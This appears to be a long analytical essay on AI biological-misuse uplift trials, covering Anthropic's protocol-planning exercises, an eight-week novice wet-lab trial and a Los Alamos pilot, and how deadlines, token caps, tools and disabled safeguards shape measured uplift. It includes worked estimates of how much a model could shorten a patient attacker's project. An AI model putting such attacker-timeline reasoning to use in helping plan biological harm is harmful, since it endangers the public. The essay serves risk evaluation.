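The correction removes a possible bias but makes the estimate much less precise, with a standard error about 55% larger. It would also fail if the extra day helped one arm more than the other, which might happen if people with a model used the time to check its suggestions. Giving every group the same amount of time would have made the correction unnecessary.

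Counting critical failures does for a planning trial what counting completed steps does for a long task. No one in any arm wrote a protocol without a critical failure, so a trial that recorded only success would have found no difference between the models. It is hard, though, to turn the counts into a chance of success. Suppose each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of the others. The chance of avoiding all of them would be:

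Mythos Preview: (1 − 4.3/18)^18 ≈ 0.7%

Opus 4.6: (1 − 6.6/18)^18 ≈ 0.03%

Anthropic's benchmark: (1 − 1.8/18)^18 ≈ 15%

On this assumption, cutting the average by about a third makes a flawless protocol 27 times as likely. But real errors aren't independent. If nearly everyone gets the same two or three points wrong, a better model could remove most of the other errors and still leave every protocol unworkable. The two best protocols had two failures each, which is consistent with this, although two protocols are very little evidence.

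Anthropic didn't report how the protocols developed over the 16 hours. Checkpoints like those Zhang and colleagues used would have shown whether participants were still removing critical failures when time ran out, which matters for judging what an attacker with more time could do.

A companion exercise gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. External graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. The exercise had no control arm of its own, so these findings rest on the graders' judgment rather than a measured difference between groups.

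### The later exercises

Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 list no repeat of the virology protocol trial. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. The human exercises it did run for these models shifted toward teams and more open-ended problems but kept the 16-hour limit.

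For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic replaced the individuals in the catastrophic scenario trial with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. This is closer than a lone biologist to the "relatively small teams" in Anthropic's policy. Every team's plan had a critical gap. A chemical trial did keep a control arm, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet, and Anthropic reported significant uplift.

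The most informative exercise about time had a beneficial goal, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team. Expert graders estimated that work of this quality would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

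Sixteen hours is two working days, so taken literally the estimate implies that the model made the work about 36 times as fast. If the graders meant one person's working days, the estimate should be compared with the four person-days of a two-person team, and the factor falls to 18. Both figures depend on the judgement of graders who never watched anyone do the task without AI. A control arm given several months would have tested the estimate directly, but it would have cost far more than the exercise.

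Even so, this kind of estimate is useful for thinking about longer projects because it expresses uplift as time saved. If the graders are right, a capable person working full time without AI could have matched one of these plans within six months (about 130 working days), even by their highest estimate. The model would then have saved a patient attacker with the right expertise months of work without making anything newly possible. It may have done more for the generalists, since the 72.5 days might not include the time they would have needed to acquire the necessary knowledge.

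Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes a similar 16-hour exercise in which five biologists worked with language-model experts. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

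Results for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on two 16-hour scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished *within 16 hours* without the model.

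That claim depends on its time limit. A task that takes 15 working days without AI can't be done in two, but people might still manage it without AI in a month. The figures of 72.5 days for Mythos 5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2 came from different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that the newer model saves less time. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is a more meaningful comparison between models, but it still rests on graders' guesses about work that no one did.

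Mowshowitz accepts that Mythos 5.2 was only a modest improvement, but doubts that these exercises would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened. This worry is reasonable because, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, someone who had learned to correct a model's habitual mistakes could use it to make much more feasible plans. Two days may not be long enough to learn that.

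Anthropic draws nearly the opposite lesson from short exercises. In its assessment of Mythos 5, it says it gives less weight to impressive results from short-term use because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. Its testers found that over long sessions the model often lost track of constraints the user had set earlier. This fault could disrupt a six-month project much more than a 16-hour exercise. Anthropic expects better software around the model to reduce the problem, so the fault may not protect against misuse for long.

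### Why a written plan leaves out the slow part

All of these trials end before the physical work, in which an attacker would have to obtain materials, carry out the protocol and find out why it failed. Anthropic emphasises that a large gap would remain even after a perfect score on its virology trial, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

Much faster planning can shorten a project only modestly if the laboratory work takes as long as before. Suppose that planning takes 72.5 working days without a model and 2 days with one, as in the rice exercise, and that the laboratory work takes 150 days either way. The whole project shrinks from 222.5 days to 152, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast, although planning is about 36 times as fast. Instant planning would save only two more days. A trial that measures only the planning would therefore greatly overstate how much the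 model speeds up the attacker's whole project.

A better plan can also shorten the laboratory work, and a written trial doesn't measure this either. Graders read a protocol once and mark its critical failures, but an attacker with months to spare can try it, correct the error and try again. If each attempt took four weeks and revealed exactly one critical failure, which the attacker then fixed, the average protocol written with Opus 4.6 would need about 26 weeks of failed attempts before it worked, and the average one written with Mythos Preview about 17. The difference of 2.3 critical failures would save this attacker about nine weeks, even though every protocol fails at first.

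That calculation makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. An experiment may fail for several reasons at once, or because of clumsy technique rather than a flawed protocol, and the attacker has to work out which. The planning studies give some reason to doubt that novices would do this easily. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues who were 100% confident in their answers averaged only about 45% accuracy with models and 35% without. Testers of Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. An uncaught error lowers a written plan's score by a few points, but in a laboratory it could set the attacker back a month, or the attacker might never find it.

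So a planning trial can overstate or understate uplift, and more planning time would not fix this. Participants could spend the 1,040 hours of a six-month project refining a protocol and still not learn whether they could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation in the Mythos Preview card and said it was supporting longer studies of practical knowledge and laboratory skill.

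## An eight-week trial in a working laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skill directly. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and judged them by what they made there. The trial is the largest and longest of its kind so far, with 156 contact hours, nearly ten times as many as in Anthropic's planning trials. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model would help, but it is still the best evidence on how a deadline affects laboratory work.

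### Five tasks on a staggered timetable

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the control arm and 77 to the model arm. The control arm could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The model arm had the same internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the control arm admitted using AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

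The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the "core" sequence:

- cell culture, which meant keeping human cells healthy through three rounds of growth
- molecular cloning, which meant joining pieces of DNA into two specified products
- virus production, which used a harmless virus that can't multiply on its own

The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid (pipetting) and an exercise in measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

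Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

Participants could attempt each task as many times as they liked, but their time was limited because the tasks opened on different dates and some depended on others. Everyone began with pipetting. So few people passed at first that the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on, and they let anyone who still hadn't passed after ten sessions, a quarter of the trial, go on to cell culture and cloning. Virus production was open only to people who had succeeded at cell culture. Otherwise, participants could work on several tasks at once.

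| Task | Days from opening to the deadline | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 53 | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 39 | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 53 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The tasks with the least time also had the lowest success rates, but time may not have been the reason. The later tasks may have been harder, and participants chose how to divide their hours. Hong and colleagues warn that they can't separate these explanations.

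### Results at the deadline

The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five people in the control arm did so and four in the model arm, which gives a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). With counts this small, a different outcome for one person in each arm could have reversed the direction of the result. Four successes without models and five with them would have given a risk ratio of 1.23.

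Both rates were far below the median forecasts in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which were 12% without models and 27% with them. They were also lower than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had too little statistical power to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds.

The successes were concentrated in a few able people. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each arm would have managed both. Instead, five did in one arm and four in the other. This matters for misuse because an attacker need not be an average novice. Five people out of 76 learned all three core skills in 156 hours with no teacher and no AI.

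Cell culture gave the clearest sign that models helped. In the model arm, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the control arm, but the difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is less trustworthy because it brings back some self-selection.

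People with models also succeeded at cell culture sooner. With a horizon of 53 days, the restricted mean time to success was 33 days in the model arm and 39 in the control arm, a difference of six days (95% interval 1 to 11). Participants who did not succeed count as 53 days, so the difference reflects both faster and more frequent success. The medians differed more, at 31 days in the model arm and 45 in the control arm after an adjustment for dropouts.

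The six-day figure also depends on when the trial stopped. If the trial had run for another eight weeks and nobody else in either arm had succeeded, the gap would have stayed at about 14 percentage points and the average saving would have grown by 0.14 × 56, or about eight days. The researchers found no significant difference in time to success on cloning, virus production or RNA measurement, where most people in both arms had still not succeeded by the end.

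More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture using search engines and videos. The researchers had expected novices to find the task difficult, because biologists usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge cells by eye, from someone experienced.

### Progress that completion rates missed

For the four tasks after pipetting, Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to meeting the final standard. A larger share of the model arm completed 21 of the 22, and the exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary of the trial counts 16 of 17.)

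This is weaker evidence than leads in 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because nobody could reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a lead at the first step tends to reappear at all the later ones. The researchers therefore also analysed the furthest step each person reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Models therefore probably helped on each task, but the trial did not establish a benefit on any of them.

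Part of the lead may have been only a faster start. In the cloning task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, and requesting the wrong materials early doesn't save time.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks with a regression that allowed for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. They assumed that the effects of AI access on different tasks were related but not identical, so results from the other tasks could help estimate the effect on a task with very few successes.

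From this they estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the assumptions hold. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the core sequence, the same regression gave a ratio of 1.32, higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the results for the other tasks raised the estimate.

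The pooled estimate makes better use of the data than the count of nine successes does, and a modest benefit is the most reasonable reading of the trial. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks are a small sample for defining a typical one. The estimate also averages over time limits from 23 to 53 days, so 1.42 may not hold for a six-month project. Similarly, the upper limit of 2.62 makes larger effects unlikely only for these models and roughly these time limits.

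### Would more weeks have widened the gap?

Hong and colleagues say that future trials may need to run longer so that participants have enough time to finish. They also suggest that people who reached the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. They don't predict which arm would gain more from the extra weeks, and their data suggest different answers for different tasks.

In cell culture, more time would probably have narrowed the gap. The control arm reached the halfway mark only eight days before the horizon, so people in it were still succeeding late in the trial. If its curve was running two weeks behind the model arm's, it would have reached 69% after two more weeks. If the control arm instead needed 45 days for every 31 the model arm needed, it would have reached 69% around day 77, after about three and a half more weeks. Both calculations assume that the models only sped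 people up and did not enable anyone to succeed who would otherwise have failed.

Virus production is different because participants had to pass cell culture first, so those who passed sooner had more time for it. Half the model arm passed with at least 22 days left, whereas half the control arm had eight days or fewer or never passed. Fourteen people in the model arm and nine in the control arm produced the virus. The ratio of the two arms' success rates is 1.54 across all participants, but 1.23 among those who had passed cell culture (26% against 21%). About half of the model arm's proportional lead in virus production therefore came from more people passing cell culture, though this split is rough because the people who passed are no longer randomly matched groups. A longer trial would have given late starters in the control arm a fairer chance.

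The cloning and RNA measurement results suggest the opposite. Each task had an intermediate milestone, and more people in the model arm had reached it but not completed the task by the deadline.

| Task | Arm | Reached the milestone | Succeeded | Stranded between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular cloning | Control | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Molecular cloning | Model | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| RNA measurement | Control | 7 | 5 | 2 |
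| RNA measurement | Model | 14 | 8 | 6 |

If another month had allowed all the stranded participants, and nobody else, to finish, the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to 1.21 for cloning and from 1.58 to 1.97 for RNA measurement. The model arm would have gone from behind to ahead on cloning with the same models.

People who were stuck when the trial ended would not necessarily have finished with more time, because some may have made a mistake they couldn't find. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many people in the model arm failed at cloning because they followed wrong advice from the models. More weeks would help them only if they discovered the error.

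On the hard tasks, fewer than one person in five had succeeded in either arm, so both arms were still near the bottom of the success curves described in the earlier examples. If the models sped up this work at all, the absolute gap between the arms would probably have kept growing for some time after eight weeks, even if the risk ratio fell. If the models gave people a head start but then led them into the same dead ends as the control arm, the gap would have closed. The trial's results can't show which would have happened, but the researchers could have found out by setting a second deadline, for example by letting everyone who was still unsuccessful continue for another month.

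### Easier than an attack in some ways, harder in others

Several features made the trial easier than a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory, staff who tested their samples, and DNA sequencing results within a day. An attacker would have to arrange such tests without attracting attention, or do without them and lose weeks to undetected errors.

Participants also never had to use the product of one task in the next. The researchers supplied ready-made DNA for virus production, so a person who had failed at cloning could still attempt virus production. The researchers had also simplified the cloning. According to Active Site, the stand-in virus is generally simpler to build than influenza. For all these reasons, 5% or 6% is not an estimate of the share of novices who could build a dangerous virus in eight weeks, which would presumably be lower.

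The participants were not typical members of the public either. Half were studying biology or a related science. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a less able group would probably have done worse in both arms.

The trial was also harder because of two rules that a person with their own laboratory would not face. Participants could work for only four hours each weekday, so they couldn't check on their cells on a Saturday or stay late to finish a long procedure. They also couldn't study at home, where ten hours of reading a week would have added 80 hours over the eight weeks to the 156 they had.

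The participants also had to work alone. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A novice outside the trial might take a course, ask a friend with a biology degree or recruit someone who has one. The restriction probably makes uplift look larger, because it removes access to people who can answer questions, the alternative that a model most obviously replaces.

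Most of the other features affected both arms, so their effect on uplift is harder to predict than their effect on success. Free materials and quick feedback make success more common for everyone, but they might raise uplift if models are good at interpreting test results, or lower it if models would have been most useful for finding suppliers and setting up the laboratory. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, says in an essay published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. One reason they might underestimate it is that it can take months for people to learn to use a new model well and for outside developers to build useful tools around it.

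### The three-day pilot at Los Alamos

Hong and colleagues cite three earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, all very small, short or both. One of these, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless human protein, a task that normally takes about three days, with each day's work depending on the previous day's. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

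Participants who failed could try a second time, and an expert offered brief guidance to those who got stuck. A chemical test then checked whether the protein was present.

| | Control arm | Model arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical test detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a risk ratio of 3. After the second attempt, the ratio was 1.33. We would expect such a drop if the model mainly saved time, but five people per arm are too few to establish a pattern. Even if the model had no effect, random assignment would give the model arm a lead at least as large as the final one about half the time. The expert guidance also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it gave the control arm some of the help a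 model might have provided.

One person in each arm finished all three days of work but had no detectable protein. The daily checks mostly recorded whether bacteria had grown overnight, which they can do without making the protein. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing the final products against fixed standards. After the trial, but before anyone knew which results belonged to which arm, they lowered the standard for virus production because they judged it unrealistic given the small amounts of DNA they had supplied.

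The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the model. While designing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that volunteers could talk to and show their work to on camera. Some volunteers found the voice distracting, complained that it interrupted them with questions, or had trouble pointing the camera at their bench. Most ended up relying on written instructions, although the researchers had expected beginners to prefer voice and video to text. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

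The switch to o1 in the final version seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. An hour of unnecessary reading is noticeable in a three-day task but would matter much less over eight weeks, when people would also have time to learn to ask for shorter answers. A clumsy interface may therefore hinder people more in a short trial than in a long project.

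Better interfaces could still matter over longer periods. Both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, even though participants could upload photographs of their work to some of the models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices learn skills such as sterile technique more easily by watching than by reading. If so, models that can demonstrate a technique or watch someone attempt it might provide more uplift than text-based models with the same knowledge.

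People without AI could mostly complete the pilot's task, which leaves little room for a model to show a benefit. The pilot paper recommends adding obstacles, such as a tight time limit or mislabelled samples, which it suggests would be easier than finding a harder task. This would make uplift easier to detect, but it would also let researchers produce a large risk ratio by choosing a deadline that the control arm can barely meet. The result would be informative about an attacker in a hurry but could badly mislead readers about a patient one.

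### The search for a longer trial

A longer wet-lab trial would be expensive, though perhaps less so than expected. In the METR essay, Righetti says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another AI model to an existing trial is fairly simple. Righetti would like trials about every six months and says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff.

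Active Site has said that it will repeat the trial, and the repeat appears to have begun. A description of Active Site's research stream at MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, mentions "a new 2026 novice uplift study", which Active Site expected to produce chat logs, weekly notebook entries and measures of performance on each task. The description doesn't give the study's length or size, and no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Active Site has also advertised a job running pilot experiments to estimate how much time future study tasks will need. Better estimates could prevent the problem seen in 2025, when the main tasks were too hard for nearly everyone to complete in the time available.

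A second eight-week trial would mainly measure the effect of newer models. If Active Site also lengthened the trial, a higher success rate could come from the newer models or the extra time, unless the researchers also recorded results at eight weeks. Fellows in the MATS stream may try to use data from both years to predict how the same people would have done with a different model or task, and check the predictions against real results. Similar predictions about longer deadlines would need data from at least some participants who had worked past eight weeks.

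## Limits on queries, tokens and tools

A longer trial gives participants more time, but not necessarily more help from a model, because researchers also limit how people can use it. Whether such a limit affects the result depends on how much use the rules allow, how much participants actually use the model, and how much use would improve their results. Participants often use the model much less than the rules allow, and none of the biology trials measured how much use would improve their results.

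If a participant wants to ask 20 questions in a session and only the first five would help, a cap of 50 changes nothing and a cap of ten just saves some wasted effort. Only a cap below five lowers the measured uplift. A tight cap therefore doesn't prove that a trial underestimated a model, and participants may not get everything they could from a model even with unlimited questions.

### The forms a cap takes

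The most obvious cap is on the number of requests. In their study of biology novices, Zhang and colleagues describe only one rate limit, which applied to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a detailed report. Participants could make one request an hour, and the researchers advised them to use the tool judiciously. They used it in only 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. The hourly cap can't have stopped anyone in the other 62.5%, but the advice may have, because people who know that requests are scarce may save them for harder problems and end up not using them.

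Token caps matter most for agents, which are models running in software that lets them take many steps by themselves, such as searching, writing code and running it. An agent can use tokens much faster than a person at a keyboard. In one of Anthropic's automated biology tests, a model may use a million tokens in two hours. The heaviest user in the eight-week laboratory trial used 1.4 million in 156 hours, about a fiftieth of that pace. (The two counts may not cover exactly the same text.)

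Restricting people to a chat window also limits how much they can use a model, because they have to type every request and read every answer. A large token allowance may therefore go mostly unused. Participants in the laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. More tokens would have made little difference to most of them unless they could also delegate whole tasks to an agent.

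The laboratory trial had no stated limit on prompts, but access ended with each session, so someone who thought of a question in the evening had to wait until the next session to ask it.

A lack of suitable tools can limit participants more than a cap on queries. For the cloning task, participants needed the models to analyse DNA sequences, but Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Asking the same model again does little to fix such errors. Software that checks sequences might have caught many of them, and the researchers point to newer biology-specific systems that make fewer. Anthropic gives the model search and research tools in its human trials but adds specialised tools in some automated tests, so people and agents don't always have the same tools.

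Some caps are accidental. While testing Mythos Preview on AI research tasks, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), even models that could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and says the corrected scores didn't change its earlier conclusions.

Ordinary customers face usage caps, so an uncapped trial isn't necessarily the most realistic. A writer for R&D World used up a five-hour subscription allowance in about 20 minutes with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. An attacker with money can buy more usage, and one with a downloaded model has no provider to impose a limit, so commercial caps mainly restrict people with small budgets.

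### Heavy users in the laboratory trial

Over eight weeks, the 75 people who stayed in the laboratory trial's model arm beyond the first two days each used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million. About 40% of the arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine, but this figure excludes any uploads to Claude, which the researchers couldn't count.

If too little model use had been holding people back, we might expect heavier users to have done better. Hong and colleagues tested this for cell culture, the only one of the later tasks with enough successes. Within the model arm, the odds ratio for heavier use, measured in average tokens per session, was 1.39 (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploading more images, it was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). The researchers say this is evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use brings more success. They suggest that using the models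 well may take more skill than participants had developed.

Lack of skill is a plausible explanation, but the interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion. It ranges from 29% lower odds of success for heavier users to 2.7 times the odds. Even a precise estimate would not show what a larger allowance would do, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the models but participants decided how much to use them.

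In an invented example, half the people in a model arm are able, ask few questions and succeed 80% of the time. The other half struggle, ask three times as many questions and succeed 40% of the time. If the strugglers had asked as few questions as the able people, only 20% of them would have succeeded. The extra questions doubled their success rate, but a researcher who looked only at the correlation between questions asked and success would wrongly conclude that heavy use was harmful.

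Motivation can cause the opposite error. A determined participant may ask more questions and work more carefully at the bench, so heavy use would correlate with success even if the extra questions didn't help.

Success can also lead to more use. In the laboratory trial, people who passed cell culture could move on to virus production, which gave them new things to ask about. The token average covered the whole trial, so it included questions people asked after passing, which can't have helped them pass.

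### When the model works alone

Comparing people who use models with models working alone gives a better idea of whether the people had too few queries. Zhang and colleagues put most of their test questions directly to the models, without examples or follow-up, while the novices could consult several models as often as they liked.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
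| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices. On the molecular biology test, the novices could have nearly doubled their average score by copying the best model's answers. But they could not have known in advance which model was best, so the average model is a fairer comparison. On the pathogen test, the novices only tied with the average model.

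A shortage of queries can't explain these results, because one prompt per question was enough for the models to score higher. The novices may have trusted the models too little. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes relied too little on models that knew more than they did, and observe that greater deference went with better scores. (That is another correlation, so it has the same weaknesses as the one between tokens and success.)

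Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception, and Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that a back-and-forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants found exam questions posted in full online. Novices also beat the average model on the long virology task, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and refusals were scored as zero.

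Anthropic's trial of virus protocols included a similar comparison. Besides the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the model by itself five times as an agent with more tools. It wanted to know whether a lack of tools or poor elicitation was holding the participants back. (Elicitation means getting from a model the best performance it can give.) The agent runs averaged 4.0 critical failures and the biologists 4.3. If protocols vary with a standard deviation of two failures, the same guess as before, the standard error of the difference is:

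2 × √(1/5 + 1/12) ≈ 1.06

A gap of 0.3 is therefore no evidence of a real difference. Each agent run had three to five critical failures, which put it between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists. The best biologist's protocol had two critical failures.

An agent with more tools and no person directing it didn't produce clearly better protocols than the participants using chat, so chat access probably wasn't their main limitation. More surprisingly, up to 16 hours of work by a PhD-level biologist added nothing measurable to what the model could do alone. But the comparison both removed the person and added tools. A biologist directing the better-equipped agent might have done better than either the agent alone or a biologist using chat, and Anthropic didn't test that combination.

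### A million tokens against three hours

The most direct criticism of a token allowance concerns an automated test of Mythos 5.1. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied measurements for a small set of RNA sequences. The model had to predict the results for other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. This wasn't an uplift trial, because nobody used the model, but Anthropic compared the scores with those of 57 specialists whom Dyno had tested since 2018.

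The specialists were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a GPU (a chip for heavy computation) and one million tokens. Anthropic reports that the model's average beat the 75th percentile of the specialists on design and the 90th on prediction. One of its eight attempts beat the best specialist at prediction.

Critics object that the comparison favoured the specialists. They price a million tokens at about $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimate that the specialists had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens, so the critics want Anthropic to raise the token allowance, show how the score changes with it or justify the current figure. They still agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare expertise needed to develop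 a new kind of biological weapon, which is the threshold this test helps to assess.

The criticism is fair, but equal spending is the wrong standard for a test of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attacker could buy 100 million tokens for at most $4,000, and would have no reason to stop at the amount that matched a specialist's wages. Whether the score is still rising when the allowance runs out matters more than whether spending is equal.

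A fixed token limit can also become more restrictive as models change. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the same million tokens as Mythos 5.1, which makes the two models easy to compare. But R&D World reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as its predecessor. If Mythos 5.1 shows a similar increase, it can do less work on the problem with a million tokens than an earlier model could.

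Anthropic's system card describes a second version of the test that the critics don't mention. Each model had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the critics were right to suspect that the standard version didn't show the best the model could do. But Anthropic had changed the time, the tokens and the information together, and the graded reports alone could explain the gain. Runs with the larger budget and no reports would help show whether they do.

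In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to report results under alternative test conditions and to describe how the human and AI tests differed. Reporting the second version at least follows this advice. Anthropic also states how the tests differed, warning that the specialists' scores aren't comparable with results from the second version because the specialists never saw earlier attempts.

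Anthropic also accepts that time-limited tests can miss some of the risk, and says even experienced researchers struggle to get the most scientific help from a model. In its experience, better prompting and software reduce Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort". If so, a larger allowance might raise scores on a well-defined task like this one without giving an attacker the judgement a whole project requires.

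### Randomizing the allowance

To measure how much a larger prompt allowance helps participants, researchers would have to assign the allowance at random. They could split the model arm into groups with 5 prompts per session, 20 prompts per session and no cap, and keep a control arm without a model. They would then compare all participants by assigned group, including those who didn't use all their prompts.

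The caps have to be low enough to change what people do. When participants average 23 prompts a day, a cap of 50 would probably restrict few of them. It is harder to test the effect of *more* use than people choose, since raising a ceiling doesn't make anyone ask more questions. Researchers could give a random half of the model arm access at home or an agent to direct. They could also simply encourage a random half to use the model more, and then estimate:

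effect of extra use = (success rate with encouragement − success rate without) / (average use with encouragement − average use without)

If encouragement raised average use from 400,000 to 600,000 tokens and success from 54% to 58%, each extra 100,000 tokens would have added about two percentage points among people who used the model more because of the encouragement. This estimate is valid only if encouragement affects success solely through the amount of use. A lesson in prompting would violate that assumption because it would also improve each prompt. Researchers could randomize such lessons separately to learn whether prompting skill or the amount of use limited success more.

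The main difficulty is sample size. Detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70% with 80% power takes about 350 people in each group, and the laboratory trial had 77 in its whole model arm. Written tasks need far fewer participants because one person can answer many questions. Researchers could vary the allowance from question to question, much as Zhang and colleagues alternated access to models.

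### When more queries would help

Extra queries help most when each attempt is cheap and the user can tell whether it worked. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each attempt has about a 5% chance of being right, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one right answer and fifty give 92%. A programmer who can run each attempt gets the full benefit of the extra attempts, and so does an attacker in many hacking tasks, where it is soon obvious whether an attempt has worked. A novice who can't tell good answers from bad ones gets no benefit, because picking one of fifty answers at random still gives about a 5% chance of being right.

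In a laboratory, the limit is often how long it takes to check whether an attempt worked. If each attempt takes four weeks, an attacker can make only six in six months, and the chance of success is 26% no matter how many questions they can ask. Even a fast test may not help much if the steps before it are slow. In the laboratory trial's cloning task, sequencing took only a day, but participants first had to select the materials, join the DNA, grow it in bacteria and purify it, and a larger query allowance would not have made the bacteria grow faster.

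Repeated attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. If a model keeps making the same mistake, asking a different model may help more than asking the same one again.

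## Which model the participants are given

Researchers choose which version of the model to give participants, whether to leave its safeguards on, and what to do if a better model comes out during the trial. These choices matter because a larger allowance doesn't help someone whose model refuses the question or gets the answer wrong. Researchers also choose the control arm's tools, which affect measured uplift just as much.

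### Safeguards on or off

In RAND's 2024 trial, the teams used public models with their usual refusals. In OpenAI's trial, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the PhDs in the model arm got a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students got the standard version.

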